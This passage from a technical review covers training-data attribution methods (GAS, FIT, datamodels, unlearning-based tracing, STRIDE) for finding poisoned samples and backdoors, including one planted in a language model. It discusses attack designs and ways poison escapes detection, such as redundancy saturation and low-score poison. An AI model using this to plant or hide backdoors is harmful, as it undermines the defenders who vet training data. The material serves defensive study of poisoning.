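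DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the Hessian but simplifies it. It starts from a common approximation, the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix I, where gᵢ is short for g(zᵢ). Inverting that average is expensive, so DataInf averages the inverses instead:

((1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each inverse on the right has a closed form, (1/λ)(I − gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)), so the whole calculation needs only dot products between gradients. DataInf does this separately for each layer, usually on LoRA adapters.

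LoGra, by Choe and colleagues, compresses the gradients. In a linear layer, the gradient for one word piece is the product δxᵀ of two vectors, the layer's input x and the gradient δ at its output. LoGra projects each vector onto fewer dimensions before multiplying them, then applies an influence-function formula to the compressed gradients. If both vectors shrink from 4,096 to 64 dimensions, the layer's gradient shrinks from about 16.8 million numbers to 4,096. A 2026 successor, LoRIF, compresses these small matrices further and has scaled gradient attribution to models with 70 billion parameters.

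Datamodels score samples without gradients. The experimenter trains many models, often thousands, on random subsets of the training data and records each model's output on the query. A linear regression then predicts the output from which samples were in each subset, and each sample's coefficient is its score. Khaddaj and colleagues base their backdoor detector on such scores. Metagradient methods such as MAGIC instead differentiate through an entire training run to calculate how the query's output would respond to a small change in each training sample's weight. They do not assume that the loss is convex or that training has reached a minimum.

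### A test with handwritten zeros

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested four standard estimators on a task they made unrealistically easy. They added 150 MNIST images of handwritten zeros, all labeled "airplane", to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of frogs and airplanes. They trained 30 small image networks on this data and queried each with a new handwritten zero.

The 150 zeros clearly caused the behaviour, because networks trained with them always classified new zeros as "airplane", while networks trained without them assigned new zeros to the two classes almost at random. The zeros also look nothing like the rest of the training set. A good attribution method should have ranked them highest.

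None of the four did so consistently, even in the top five places, though TracInCP came closest. Influence functions gave their highest scores to frog images, which don't have the label the attribution was supposed to explain.

### The low-loss penalty

The cause was the training loss. The networks learned the zeros so well that their loss on them was usually several orders of magnitude lower than on the frogs and aeroplanes, and the gradients were correspondingly small. The chain rule shows why the two go together. If a is the model's raw output, then

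g(zᵢ) = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂θ

and the first factor approaches zero as the prediction approaches the label. Under cross-entropy loss, its size for the sample's own label is 1 − p. A training sample that the model labels correctly with 99.99% confidence has a factor of 0.0001, and one with 60% confidence has a factor of 0.4, which is 4,000 times as large.

All four estimators multiply by this factor, so they rank samples the model has learned well as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that for models with a single output and common losses such as logistic and squared loss, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor. The relationship usually holds with several classes, but there are exceptions.

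The penalty is large for backdoor samples because they are so similar. Once a model has learned the trigger from 149 poisoned samples, its loss on the 150th is almost zero, even if it has barely trained on that one. Each sample therefore gets a low gradient score, even though the group strongly influences the model. Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this same low loss to detect poisoned samples.

Low loss on the poison affects dynamic estimators less than static ones because dynamic estimators include early checkpoints, when that loss is still high. Static estimators use only the final model, when the loss may be almost zero. Plain TracIn is also sensitive to batch order because it scores a sample only when the sample appears in a batch. In the third epoch of the test, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so two identical zeros could get very different scores if one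 appeared earlier. TracInCP avoids this by scoring all samples at the same checkpoints.

### Renormalisation and GAS

The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this renormalisation, and it has a simple effect on a dot product, which is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

g(zᵢ) · g(q) = ‖g(zᵢ)‖ · ‖g(q)‖ · cos(g(zᵢ), g(q))

Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A poisoned sample has a gradient of length 0.01 that points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, so its score is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. A clean sample has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of only 0.1, so it scores 0.1, about 11 times as high. Dividing each score by the gradient lengths gives the poisoned sample 0.9 and the clean one 0.1, so the poisoned sample now ranks higher.

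Applied to TracInCP, renormalisation gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(zᵢ, q) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) cos(g(zᵢ; θₜ₋₁), g(q; θₜ₋₁))

The query's gradient needs the same treatment as the training samples' gradients. In a static method, its length multiplies every score equally, so it can't change the ranking. But in a method that sums scores over checkpoints, a query gradient of length 10 early in training and 0.1 later would give the early checkpoint a hundred times the weight of the later one.

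On the handwritten zeros, renormalisation improved AUPRC by up to 25 times, and the top five samples for every renormalised estimator were consistently zeros. GAS did best. Hammoudeh and Lowd also divided TracInCP's scores by only the size of ∂L/∂a, the part of the gradient that comes directly from the loss, and the resulting average AUPRC of 0.998 supports the diagnosis.

A second version, GAS-L, divides each layer's gradient by that gradient's length. In the image backdoor experiments, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the query gradient's length. Ordinary renormalisation keeps that imbalance, so it could miss a match in the middle layers.

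Renormalisation turns the score into a cosine, which ignores gradient length, although a sample with a large gradient moves the model more in one step. GAS therefore does not estimate how much the query's loss would rise if the sample were missing. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) interprets dividing by length as favouring samples that change the query's loss a lot relative to their effect on the loss overall. This keeps samples with huge gradients from ranking near the top for many unrelated queries. It also suits backdoors, which are meant to affect only triggered inputs.

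Renormalisation also helped when the training data contained no planted samples. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose CIFAR-10 test images that models misclassified 10% to 20% of the time, removed the training images with the highest scores for each, and trained 20 new models without them. A better ranking should make the new models misclassify the test image more often. Averaged over five pairs of classes, the renormalised version of each estimator they tested did as well as the original or better, whatever share of the data they removed. They left out representer points, which had done worse than random removal. These were two-class problems on small images, but the result is evidence that renormalisation helps with more than triggers.

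Gradient direction can still be misleading. Kim and colleagues rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured text, and measured the cosines between the resulting language-model gradients. After correction for noise, the average cosine was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in similar formats and close to 0 for the same benchmark in dissimilar formats. Ranking samples by cosine may therefore select clean samples that only share the query's format. It also helps little when poisoned and clean samples look alike, which is the reason Li and colleagues give for the poor results of gradient methods on their own language-model backdoors.

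### Four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the estimators on four published attacks, two of which are backdoors. In the speech backdoor, a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording of a spoken digit makes the model classify it as the next digit up, so "three" becomes "four". The vision backdoor uses pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and its trigger is either one altered pixel, four altered pixels, or faint noise blended into the whole image.

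The other two attacks have no trigger. Each makes the model misclassify one particular test example, which the attacker leaves unaltered. The text attack poisons a set of film reviews so that a 125-million-parameter language model misjudges the sentiment of a chosen review. The vision attack, by Zhu and colleagues, is a clean-label attack that slightly alters images from the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The representations of the altered images surround that of the chosen test image, so the model assigns the test image to that class.

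In each test, the query was an attacked example with the label the model wrongly gave it. The table shows the average AUPRC for finding the poisoned samples.

| | Speech backdoor | Vision backdoor | Text poison | Vision poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 21 to 28 among about 3,000 | 150 of 10,000 | 50 among about 67,000 | 50 of 25,000 |
| GAS | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GAS-L | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
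| TracInCP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| TracIn | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| Representer points | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | about 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |

GAS and GAS-L beat all four standard estimators on every attack. The gap was largest on the text attack, where influence functions performed close to chance and GAS was almost perfect. Influence functions did fairly well on speech, so the low-loss penalty doesn't always make the ranking poor. Renormalising the two static estimators improved them on all four attacks, usually about tenfold, but GAS still did better.

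The amount of poison mattered less than it does for spectral signatures. On the text attack, GAS scored 0.999 with only ten poisoned reviews. On the vision backdoor, its score fell from 0.98 at a poison rate of 5% to 0.85 at 1%. These tests left out attacks too weak to work, so they don't show how well GAS detects a handful of poisoned samples when the attack fails. The difference from spectral signatures makes sense because they work only when the poison dominates the variation within a class, whereas GAS needs only a strong match with the query, which fifty samples can provide as well as five thousand.

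High AUPRC also led to successful removal. Hammoudeh and Lowd repeatedly deleted the samples with the most extreme scores and retrained until the model stopped giving the query the attacker's label. This stopping rule guarantees the 0% attack success rate they report for the query, so other triggered inputs are a fairer test. After removal with GAS for a single query, the attack success rate across all the speech backdoor's targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and that of the vision backdoor fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

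GAS removed very little clean data. On the vision backdoor, it removed 88% of the poisoned images (about 131) and 0.5% of the clean ones (about 49). On the vision poisoning attack, it removed 65% of the poisoned images and about five clean ones. That was enough to stop the attack, but an investigator who wanted a full list of the poisoned images would have missed about a third of them.

### A specialised filter and the value of the query

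For the vision poison, Hammoudeh and Lowd added Deep k-NN to the comparison, a defence that Peri and colleagues built specifically to stop this attack. It compares each training sample with its nearest neighbours in representation space and removes the sample if most of them have a different label. The attack should produce such mismatches because it moves images of one class towards a test image of another.

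Deep k-NN's average AUPRC was 0.09, compared with 0.90 for GAS. Across the four pairs of classes, Deep k-NN scored between 0.03 and 0.21 and GAS between 0.85 and 0.96. Even uncorrected TracInCP, at 0.52, scored much higher than Deep k-NN.

Part of this gap comes from the purpose of Deep k-NN. It makes a yes-or-no decision about each sample, so the researchers had to rank samples by how many more of their neighbours had the most common label than had the sample's own label. Peri and colleagues wanted to stop the attack and accepted losing clean images. They report removing 4.3% of the clean data on average. In a training set of 25,000 images, that would mean removing more than 1,000 clean images along with at most 50 poisoned ones, a precision below 5%.

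GAS also received a query, made up of the image that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify and the wrong label. Deep k-NN had to search the whole training set for suspicious samples without one. The result shows that a general attribution method, once corrected for the low-loss penalty and given the right query, can beat a filter designed for the attack. It doesn't show whether GAS would win without the query or how well Deep k-NN would do with one.

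GAS was also slower. On one older GPU, it took almost seven hours to rank the training set for a single query, while Deep k-NN took four minutes. Processing 135 queries together reduced GAS's average to about 35 minutes per query.

To build a query, the investigator must choose both the right input and a number that represents the output, and the choice of number can matter as much as the attribution method. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, using multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. The trigger led to a wrong answer only in certain contexts. TracIn's AUPRC was 0.48 when they measured the output by the loss averaged over the whole response, and 0.87 when they used the model's raw score for the chosen answer. Random ranking scored about 0.1. The loss includes every word of the explanation, which dilutes the part that the attacker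 changed.

No measure was best for every method. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, switching the measure from the loss to the raw score of the correct class raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered the AUPRC of influence functions from 0.54 to 0.42. Someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour would not know in advance which combination of measure and method to trust.

### Finding the attacked example with FIT

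Hammoudeh and Lowd's FIT method finds an unknown query by searching a collection of test examples and looking at how each one's GAS scores are distributed over the training set. The scores roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary test example, but for an attacked one the poisoned samples form a separate bump at the high end.

FIT treats each test example in turn as the query and computes the GAS score vᵢ of every training sample. It then converts each score into a distance from the centre:

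σᵢ = (vᵢ − median) / Q

Q measures the spread of the scores using the gaps between pairs of them. Both the median and Q stay stable when a minority of the scores are extreme, whereas the poison would inflate an ordinary mean and standard deviation. FIT takes the κ-th largest σᵢ as the test example's suspicion score. With κ = 10, for instance, an example ranks high only if at least ten training samples have an unusually strong influence on it. The most suspicious test example then becomes the query for finding and removing the poison.

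GAS found attacked examples very well on three of the attacks, with an average AUPRC of 0.98 on the speech backdoor, 0.95 on the vision backdoor and 0.98 on the text attack. On the vision poison, it averaged 0.83. Only one example was under attack there, so AUPRC equals 1 divided by that example's rank, and an average of 0.83 means the example ranked first in at least 65% of the trials. GAS-L averaged 0.48 on that attack, although it was nearly as good as GAS at finding the poisoned samples once it had the query.

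FIT brings attribution closer to filters in the information it requires, because users don't have to identify the wrong output. Unlike a filter, it still needs an attacked example in its collection. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect FIT to fail if there are fewer than κ poisoned samples, or if poison makes up about 10% of the data and is too common to stand out. An attacker could also try to craft poison with low GAS scores.

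### Tracing poison from a known misclassification

Shan and colleagues address the group effect differently, with a tool used after an attack, when the model's owner has found one misclassified input and wants to know which training data caused the error. The tool repeatedly divides the training set in two and discards groups that were not responsible, rather than scoring each sample.

1. For each training sample, compute the gradient of the final layer's parameters, using a "no knowledge" label that gives every class the same probability.
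2. Divide the samples into two clusters with a version of k-means.
3. Make the model forget one cluster by fine-tuning it to give equal probabilities on those samples while keeping its predictions on the rest.
4. Check the model's loss on the known misclassification. If the loss has not risen, the attack did not need that cluster, so discard it.
5. Divide what is left and continue until no further cluster can go.

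The "no knowledge" label in step 1 avoids the low-loss penalty. When a model is very confident about a training sample, its loss is small on the sample's own label but large on the "no knowledge" label, so the gradient computed with the latter doesn't vanish.

The test in step 4 can separate poisoned clusters from clean ones by a wide margin. In a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's loss on the misclassified image was 0.09. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while unlearning the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91. Unlearning clean data makes the attack slightly stronger because poisoned samples then make up a larger share of the remaining data.

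The tool's precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8% across nine combinations of attack and dataset, including images, faces and malware. Influence functions stayed below 69% on both measures on the CIFAR-10 BadNets attack. The poisoned samples that the tool missed seem to have contributed little to the attack's success. In an attack that used real eyeglasses as the trigger, leaving out the missed samples lowered the success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned samples.

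Shan and colleagues compared their tool with several defences, including spectral signatures and Deep k-NN. The figures below are precision and recall.

| Attack | Defence | Result for the defence | Result for the tracing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 95.3% / 92.4% | 99.5% / 98.9% |
| Eyeglasses as trigger, faces | Spectral signatures | 43.2% / 67.4% | 99.5% / 97.1% |
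| Malware backdoor | Spectral signatures | 2.1% / 15.1% | 99.2% / 98.2% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | Deep k-NN | 36.1% / 74.3% | 98.4% / 96.8% |

Bullseye Polytope is a stronger relative of the vision poison in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests. Spectral signatures did well on the simple BadNets attack with 10% of the training set poisoned, whereas Tamang's spectral scores were close to chance at that rate, so a half-poisoned class may not always defeat the filter. On the harder attacks, the tracing tool did far better. Like GAS, it had an example of the attack to work from, and the defences did not use one.

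The tool's result is in effect an accusation against a data supplier, so errors are serious. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might construct a misclassification that the tool wrongly traces to an innocent supplier, and they recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

They also tested it on misclassifications not caused by poison, which were either ordinary mistakes or the result of inputs that an attacker had altered after training. The tool should recognise these cases in the first round, because forgetting either half of the training data disturbs the misclassification, so neither half can be discarded. It raised no false alarms in these tests. When a behaviour depends on data throughout the training set, the tool should report that no small group of samples is responsible. It does not rank the many samples that each contributed a little.

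## Attribution without a known trigger, tested against four filters

GAS and the tracing tool both start from an output already known to be wrong, which most backdoor filters do not have. Khaddaj and colleagues built a detector from attribution scores that needs no such output, and ran it on the same eight poisoned datasets as activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and inverse self-paced learning. None of the five methods received an example of the backdoor at work.

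Of the methods tested, only the attribution detector stopped all eight attacks. But without a query, it must rely on an assumption about how backdoors differ from the rest of the data, as the filters do.

### Triggers and natural features

The theory behind SPECTRE assumes that clean representations follow a bell-shaped distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of how photographs themselves are distributed. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without such a description, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data.

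Khaddaj and colleagues' example of cats in hats shows that an attacker can plant a trigger that looks natural. Natural features can also act as triggers, and besides the tennis ball, they cite deer antlers in CIFAR-10. Pasting antlers onto images of other classes makes models more likely to classify them as deer, although nobody tampered with the training data. A method that searches for the training samples behind this effect should return ordinary photographs of deer. The training set contains no information showing that an attacker added the hats but not the antlers.

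*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patches and other patterns that consistently cause misclassification in models nobody poisoned, including a sentiment classifier. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) used objects already present in a public photo collection as triggers. Models trained on the resulting datasets learned the backdoors and lost only a little accuracy on clean inputs.

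Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related impossibility result. Their detector has to decide whether an attacker replaced part of a training set. Suppose it knows the exact distribution of clean samples but nothing about the attacker. If the number of possible samples is infinite, then for every such detector there is a combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, |X|, an error rate of α requires a training set of at least about

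N ≈ √(β|X| · ln(1/2α))

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. There are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so N would be a number with about 3,700 digits. An attacker could, for instance, draw the poisoned samples from a randomly chosen part of the clean distribution. Each one would look ordinary, and with so many possible images none would turn up suspiciously often.

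The theorem covers any change to the data, including changes that would never produce a working backdoor. A real trigger has to recur in many samples for a model to learn it, which gives a detector something to look for. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but conclude that a detector must build in some knowledge of the attacker, explicitly or implicitly.

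*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers a more limited attacker, whose strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against this attacker is exactly as hard as learning. With limited computing power, defense is easier than learning but impossible for classes of functions rich enough to hide what they compute.

Some defences guarantee protection against any attack below a certain size by training separate models on different parts of the data, so that a few poisoned samples can affect only a few of the models. Even these defences assume that each feature a model needs occurs in more samples than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because many useful features occur in only a few images. According to *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, the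 best such guarantee at the time covered 16% of CIFAR-10 against 50 poisoned images.

### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning roughly that adding one more sample with the trigger changes the model more than adding one more sample with any other feature.

They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. They measure the model's output on a sample by the margin, which is the raw score for the sample's training label minus the highest raw score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on samples with the feature when the training data include exactly k other samples that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

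s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because the model's accuracy on that breed rises quickly with each extra photograph, whereas sky and grass are weak features. For a successful backdoor with p poisoned samples, g(0) is low because a model trained without the trigger does not give the attacker's answer, and g(p) is high, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere between 0 and p.

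Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave them all the same label and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The margin on images with the square rose steadily with the number of such images in the training half, while the margin on images without it stayed flat.

The formal assumption requires more than a steep rise somewhere on the trigger's curve. If each model trains on a random share α of the data, its training set contains about αp poisoned samples. The trigger must be stronger at k = αp than every other feature that occurs in p samples. A backdoor can work perfectly and still violate this condition if its curve levels off before αp.

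A natural feature might also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a detector to flag the planted one instead. This follows from their view that triggers and features are the same kind of thing, but it doesn't help the owner of a poisoned model. If antlers were a stronger feature than a planted square, the detector could remove photographs of deer and leave the backdoor intact.

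### Estimating strength with datamodels

Khaddaj and colleagues fit a datamodel for every training sample, so every sample serves as a query and no known failure is needed. With 50,000 samples, this gives 2.5 billion weights. The weight w_z(j) estimates how much including sample j raises the margin on sample z. Because datamodels don't use gradients, the low-loss penalty does not affect them.

These weights are enough to estimate the strength of any feature. Take random training subsets of a fixed size that contain k of the p poisoned samples. Each poisoned sample is then present with probability k/p. If the subsets contain one more poisoned sample and one fewer clean one, that probability rises by 1/p, and the probability for each of the n − p clean samples falls by 1/(n − p). The expected change in the margin on z is the difference between two averages:

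(average of w_z(j) over poisoned j) − (average of w_z(j) over clean j)

Averaging this over all poisoned samples z gives the strength of the trigger. Suppose 750 triggered images raise one another's margins by 0.004 on average, while other images raise them by 0.0001. The strength is then 0.0039, so a hundred more triggered images would raise the margin by about 0.39. A randomly chosen group of 750 would have a strength near zero, because its members affect one another no more than other images affect them.

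The detector can therefore look for the strongest group of samples, meaning those that most support one another. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin relative to the datamodels' error. But a defender doesn't know p, and finding the strongest group is NP-hard even when p is known. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version of the problem.

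They replace the exact search with a faster one, which the proof does not cover:

1. Choose a group size k from ten values that double from 10 to 5,120.
2. Start with a random group of that size.
3. Swap one sample in the group for one outside it, always making the swap that increases the group's strength most, until no swap helps.
4. Do this from 1,000 random starts for each size, which gives 10,000 groups.
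5. Score each sample by adding 1/k for every final group of size k that contains it.
6. Delete the samples with the highest scores and retrain.

Dividing by k stops the large groups from dominating the scores. A random group of 5,120 is 512 times as likely to contain a given sample as a random group of 10.

### Results on eight poisoned datasets

All eight setups use CIFAR-10 and ResNet-9, a small image network that trains in about 40 seconds. In some, the trigger is a fixed mark in the top left corner, either one black pixel or a 3×3-pixel black square. In others, each poisoned training image carries one of three patterns, and the test images carry all three.

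Setups 1 to 4 are dirty-label attacks. Setups 5 to 8 are clean-label attacks that follow a design by Turner and colleagues. In setups 5 and 6, the attacker slightly alters each image to make it harder for a classifier to recognise, then adds the trigger. This pushes the model to rely on the trigger. Setups 7 and 8 skip the alteration and use more poison to compensate.

For each setup, Khaddaj and colleagues fit the datamodels by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data, then deleted the 10% of samples with the highest scores. For Setup 2, they needed subsets of 30% and deleted 20% of the samples instead. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that the retrained model classified correctly. Models trained on the poisoned data scored about 86% to 87% on clean images, so a figure in the mid-80s means the backdoor is gone.

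| Setup | Attack and poison rate | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Datamodel detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 20.2 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2 | Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | no result | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.6 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | no result | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
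| 5 | Clean-label, altered images, 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| 6 | Clean-label, altered images, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7 | Clean-label, unaltered images, 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| 8 | Clean-label, unaltered images, 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE did almost nothing to stop the dirty-label attacks. In setup 1, the attack succeeded on 88% of triggered images both before and after either filter was applied. Spectral signatures stopped the attacks in setups 5 and 6 but hardly affected those in setups 2 and 4. Setup 5 is a weak test of any method because its attack success rate was only 16% without a defence.

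Inverse self-paced learning, which looks at the model's behaviour instead of its representations, did better than the datamodel detector in each of the first six setups. Both in effect removed the backdoor, leaving attack success rates of 0.6% to 0.8% for inverse self-paced learning and 0.8% to 2.3% for the datamodel detector. The remaining gap between them in the table comes mostly from lost clean data. In setup 1, each method's retrained model was as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones, at 86% for inverse self-paced learning and 85% for the datamodel detector. Across the eight setups, inverse self-paced learning lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the datamodel detector lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

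The order changed in the last two setups, narrowly in setup 7 and clearly in setup 8. In setup 8, the attack still succeeded on 26% of triggered images after inverse self-paced learning and 25% after spectral signatures, but only 3.4% after the datamodel detector.

### Why inverse self-paced learning fell behind

Jin, Sun and Rinard developed inverse self-paced learning in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* on the assumption that clean and poisoned data are incompatible. Dirty-label poison fits this assumption well. The altered images in setups 5 and 6 have a similar effect because they resemble other classes to the model. In the paper's tests of this attack, the defence brought the success rate below 1% in 41 of 45 cases. But the tests also showed that more poison made the model more accurate on clean images of the attacked class, so the two groups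 were already compatible to some extent.

In setups 7 and 8, a poisoned image is an ordinary, correctly labelled picture with a small mark. The assumption therefore fails, which probably explains the loss. The datamodel detector requires only that triggered images support one another more strongly than images in other groups do, so it works without any conflict between poisoned and clean images.

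The defence may also fail more often when more of the data is poisoned. In Jin, Sun and Rinard's experiments, it succeeded in 50 of 55 cases when 5% of the attacked class was poisoned, 48 at 10%, and 36 at 20%.

It is unclear how many poisoned images setup 8 contains. Khaddaj and colleagues define the attacker's budget as a fraction of the whole training set. Their clean-label attacks poison only the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a 10% rate would put the trigger on every image in that class. A filter that compares images within the class would then have no clean ones for comparison. But in that case the detector, which deletes 5,000 images, would have removed most of the class if it worked well, and clean accuracy should have dropped by several points. It dropped by about two, as in other setups. The clean-label rates may instead be fractions of the target class, in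 which case setup 8 has only 500 poisoned images.

### When more poison hides the backdoor

The datamodel detector's assumption at first failed in setup 2. Khaddaj and colleagues tested it by using the true list of poisoned images to estimate how strongly the poisoned group affects each training sample. If the trigger is strong, this estimate should be high for poisoned images and low for clean ones. It separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven setups, but the AUROC was 0.609 in setup 2.

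This happened because the poisoned images were redundant. If 2,500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, a random half contains 1,250 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 24. Nearly all of the 100,000 models therefore trained on between 1,180 and 1,320 poisoned images. Any number in that range was enough for a model to learn the backdoor fully, so the margin on triggered images did not depend on the exact number. The datamodels correctly estimated a strength close to zero, and none of the poisoned images seemed to matter.

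When the subsets shrank to 30% of the data, the average number of poisoned images in each fell to 750. At that level, the margin still rose with each additional poisoned image, and the AUROC jumped to 0.993.

Leave-one-out scores fail for the same reason. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that deleting a sample removes only the information unique to it. Datamodels delete half of the data at a time, so they tolerate far more redundancy, but an attacker can still create more than they tolerate.

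A high poison rate doesn't always cause saturation. Setup 4 has the same listed rate as setup 2, and its attack succeeded on 99% of triggered images, compared with 96% in setup 2. Yet random halves worked well in setup 4, with an AUROC of 0.977. The two setups use different triggers, so how quickly the model learns a trigger presumably matters as well as the number of poisoned images.

Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the problem because they had the list of poisoned images. A defender would see only the scores, with no sign that the subsets were too large. Trying several subset sizes would be safer, but each size requires its own set of models.

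*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) handles redundancy differently, by adding a term for each pair of samples to the usual sum of individual influences. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected estimates tracked the effect of retraining without a group much better than earlier influence methods did. The pairwise terms may not be enough for a backdoor as redundant as the one in setup 2, because where the curve is flat, removing two samples together has as little effect as removing one.

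### Limits of the comparison

The AUROCs above use the true list, so they show what a perfect search could achieve. The detector's own scores were less accurate.

| Setup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC using the true list | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.983 |
| AUROC of the detector's scores | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

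The figures for setup 2 use subsets of 30%. The largest gaps are in setups 3 and 4, where the trigger was a strong feature but the search or the scoring lost much of the signal. Deleting the top-scoring tenth of samples still stopped both attacks, but an AUROC of 0.74 is much less useful for listing the responsible samples than this suggests.

The experimenters also used information that a defender would lack. Besides the 30% subsets, they deleted twice as many samples in setup 2 because they knew it contained a lot of poison. The filters had advantages too. Spectral signatures, for example, needs a limit on the amount of poison.

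Every dataset in the comparison was poisoned. The detector always deletes a fixed share of the samples, so it would delete thousands of harmless samples from a clean dataset, probably those that share some strong natural feature. Pichler and colleagues criticise the field for testing almost all defences only on backdoored models and not reporting their false alarms on clean models.

The older filters' weak results warrant some caution. Khaddaj and colleagues used code from the developers of inverse self-paced learning and public code for SPECTRE, but they reimplemented spectral signatures themselves. In setup 1, 750 wrongly labelled images would make up roughly 13% of the target class, a larger share than in the experiments where Tran and colleagues' filter worked well. ResNet-9 may also separate poisoned and clean representations less than the networks in the original papers, or the filters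 may have needed different settings. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, reports that their effectiveness varies substantially between experimental setups. Eight attacks on one small dataset with one small network are not enough evidence to decide which method is better in general.

The compute required also rules out direct use on large models. Training 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 GPUs for each setup, even though each network needed only 40 seconds. That many training runs would be infeasible for a language model that takes weeks to train.

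### Cheaper estimates and other searches without a query

Fitting the datamodels on a smaller model saves computation. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data affects models consistently across scales, so datamodel weights from a small model might replace those from a large one. For backdoors, this would also require both models to learn the trigger at a similar rate. If the larger model learned it from fewer samples, for example, it could be saturated at a subset size where the smaller one was not.

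*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. It keeps one trained language model fixed and learns a small correction to the model's outputs for each of several hundred subsets of the training data. Each correction improves predictions on its own subset and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged, which imitates the effect of training on that subset. For a given query, *STRIDE* measures how much each correction changes the loss, then looks for a small set of training samples that would explain all the changes.

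On a model with 1.38 billion parameters, this took under ten hours on one GPU. To test accuracy, Dagli and colleagues compared the predicted effects of training on different subsets with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.17, the highest of any method they tried, but far too low for the estimates to replace retraining. A search for samples that support one another would have to rely on these very noisy estimates.

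STRIDE also assumes that only a few samples matter for each query. In their largest experiment, Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets drawn from 11.4 million samples. By their formula, finding k influential samples among n takes on the order of k · ln(n/k) subsets, which is about 620 for k = 50 and about 2,700 for the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed. A redundant backdoor is therefore a hard case for this method too, and one that Dagli and colleagues did not test. Their closest experiment planted copies of mathematics problems in the fine-tuning data and used the same problems as queries. LoGra found 62% of the copies, and LoGra and STRIDE together found 74%.

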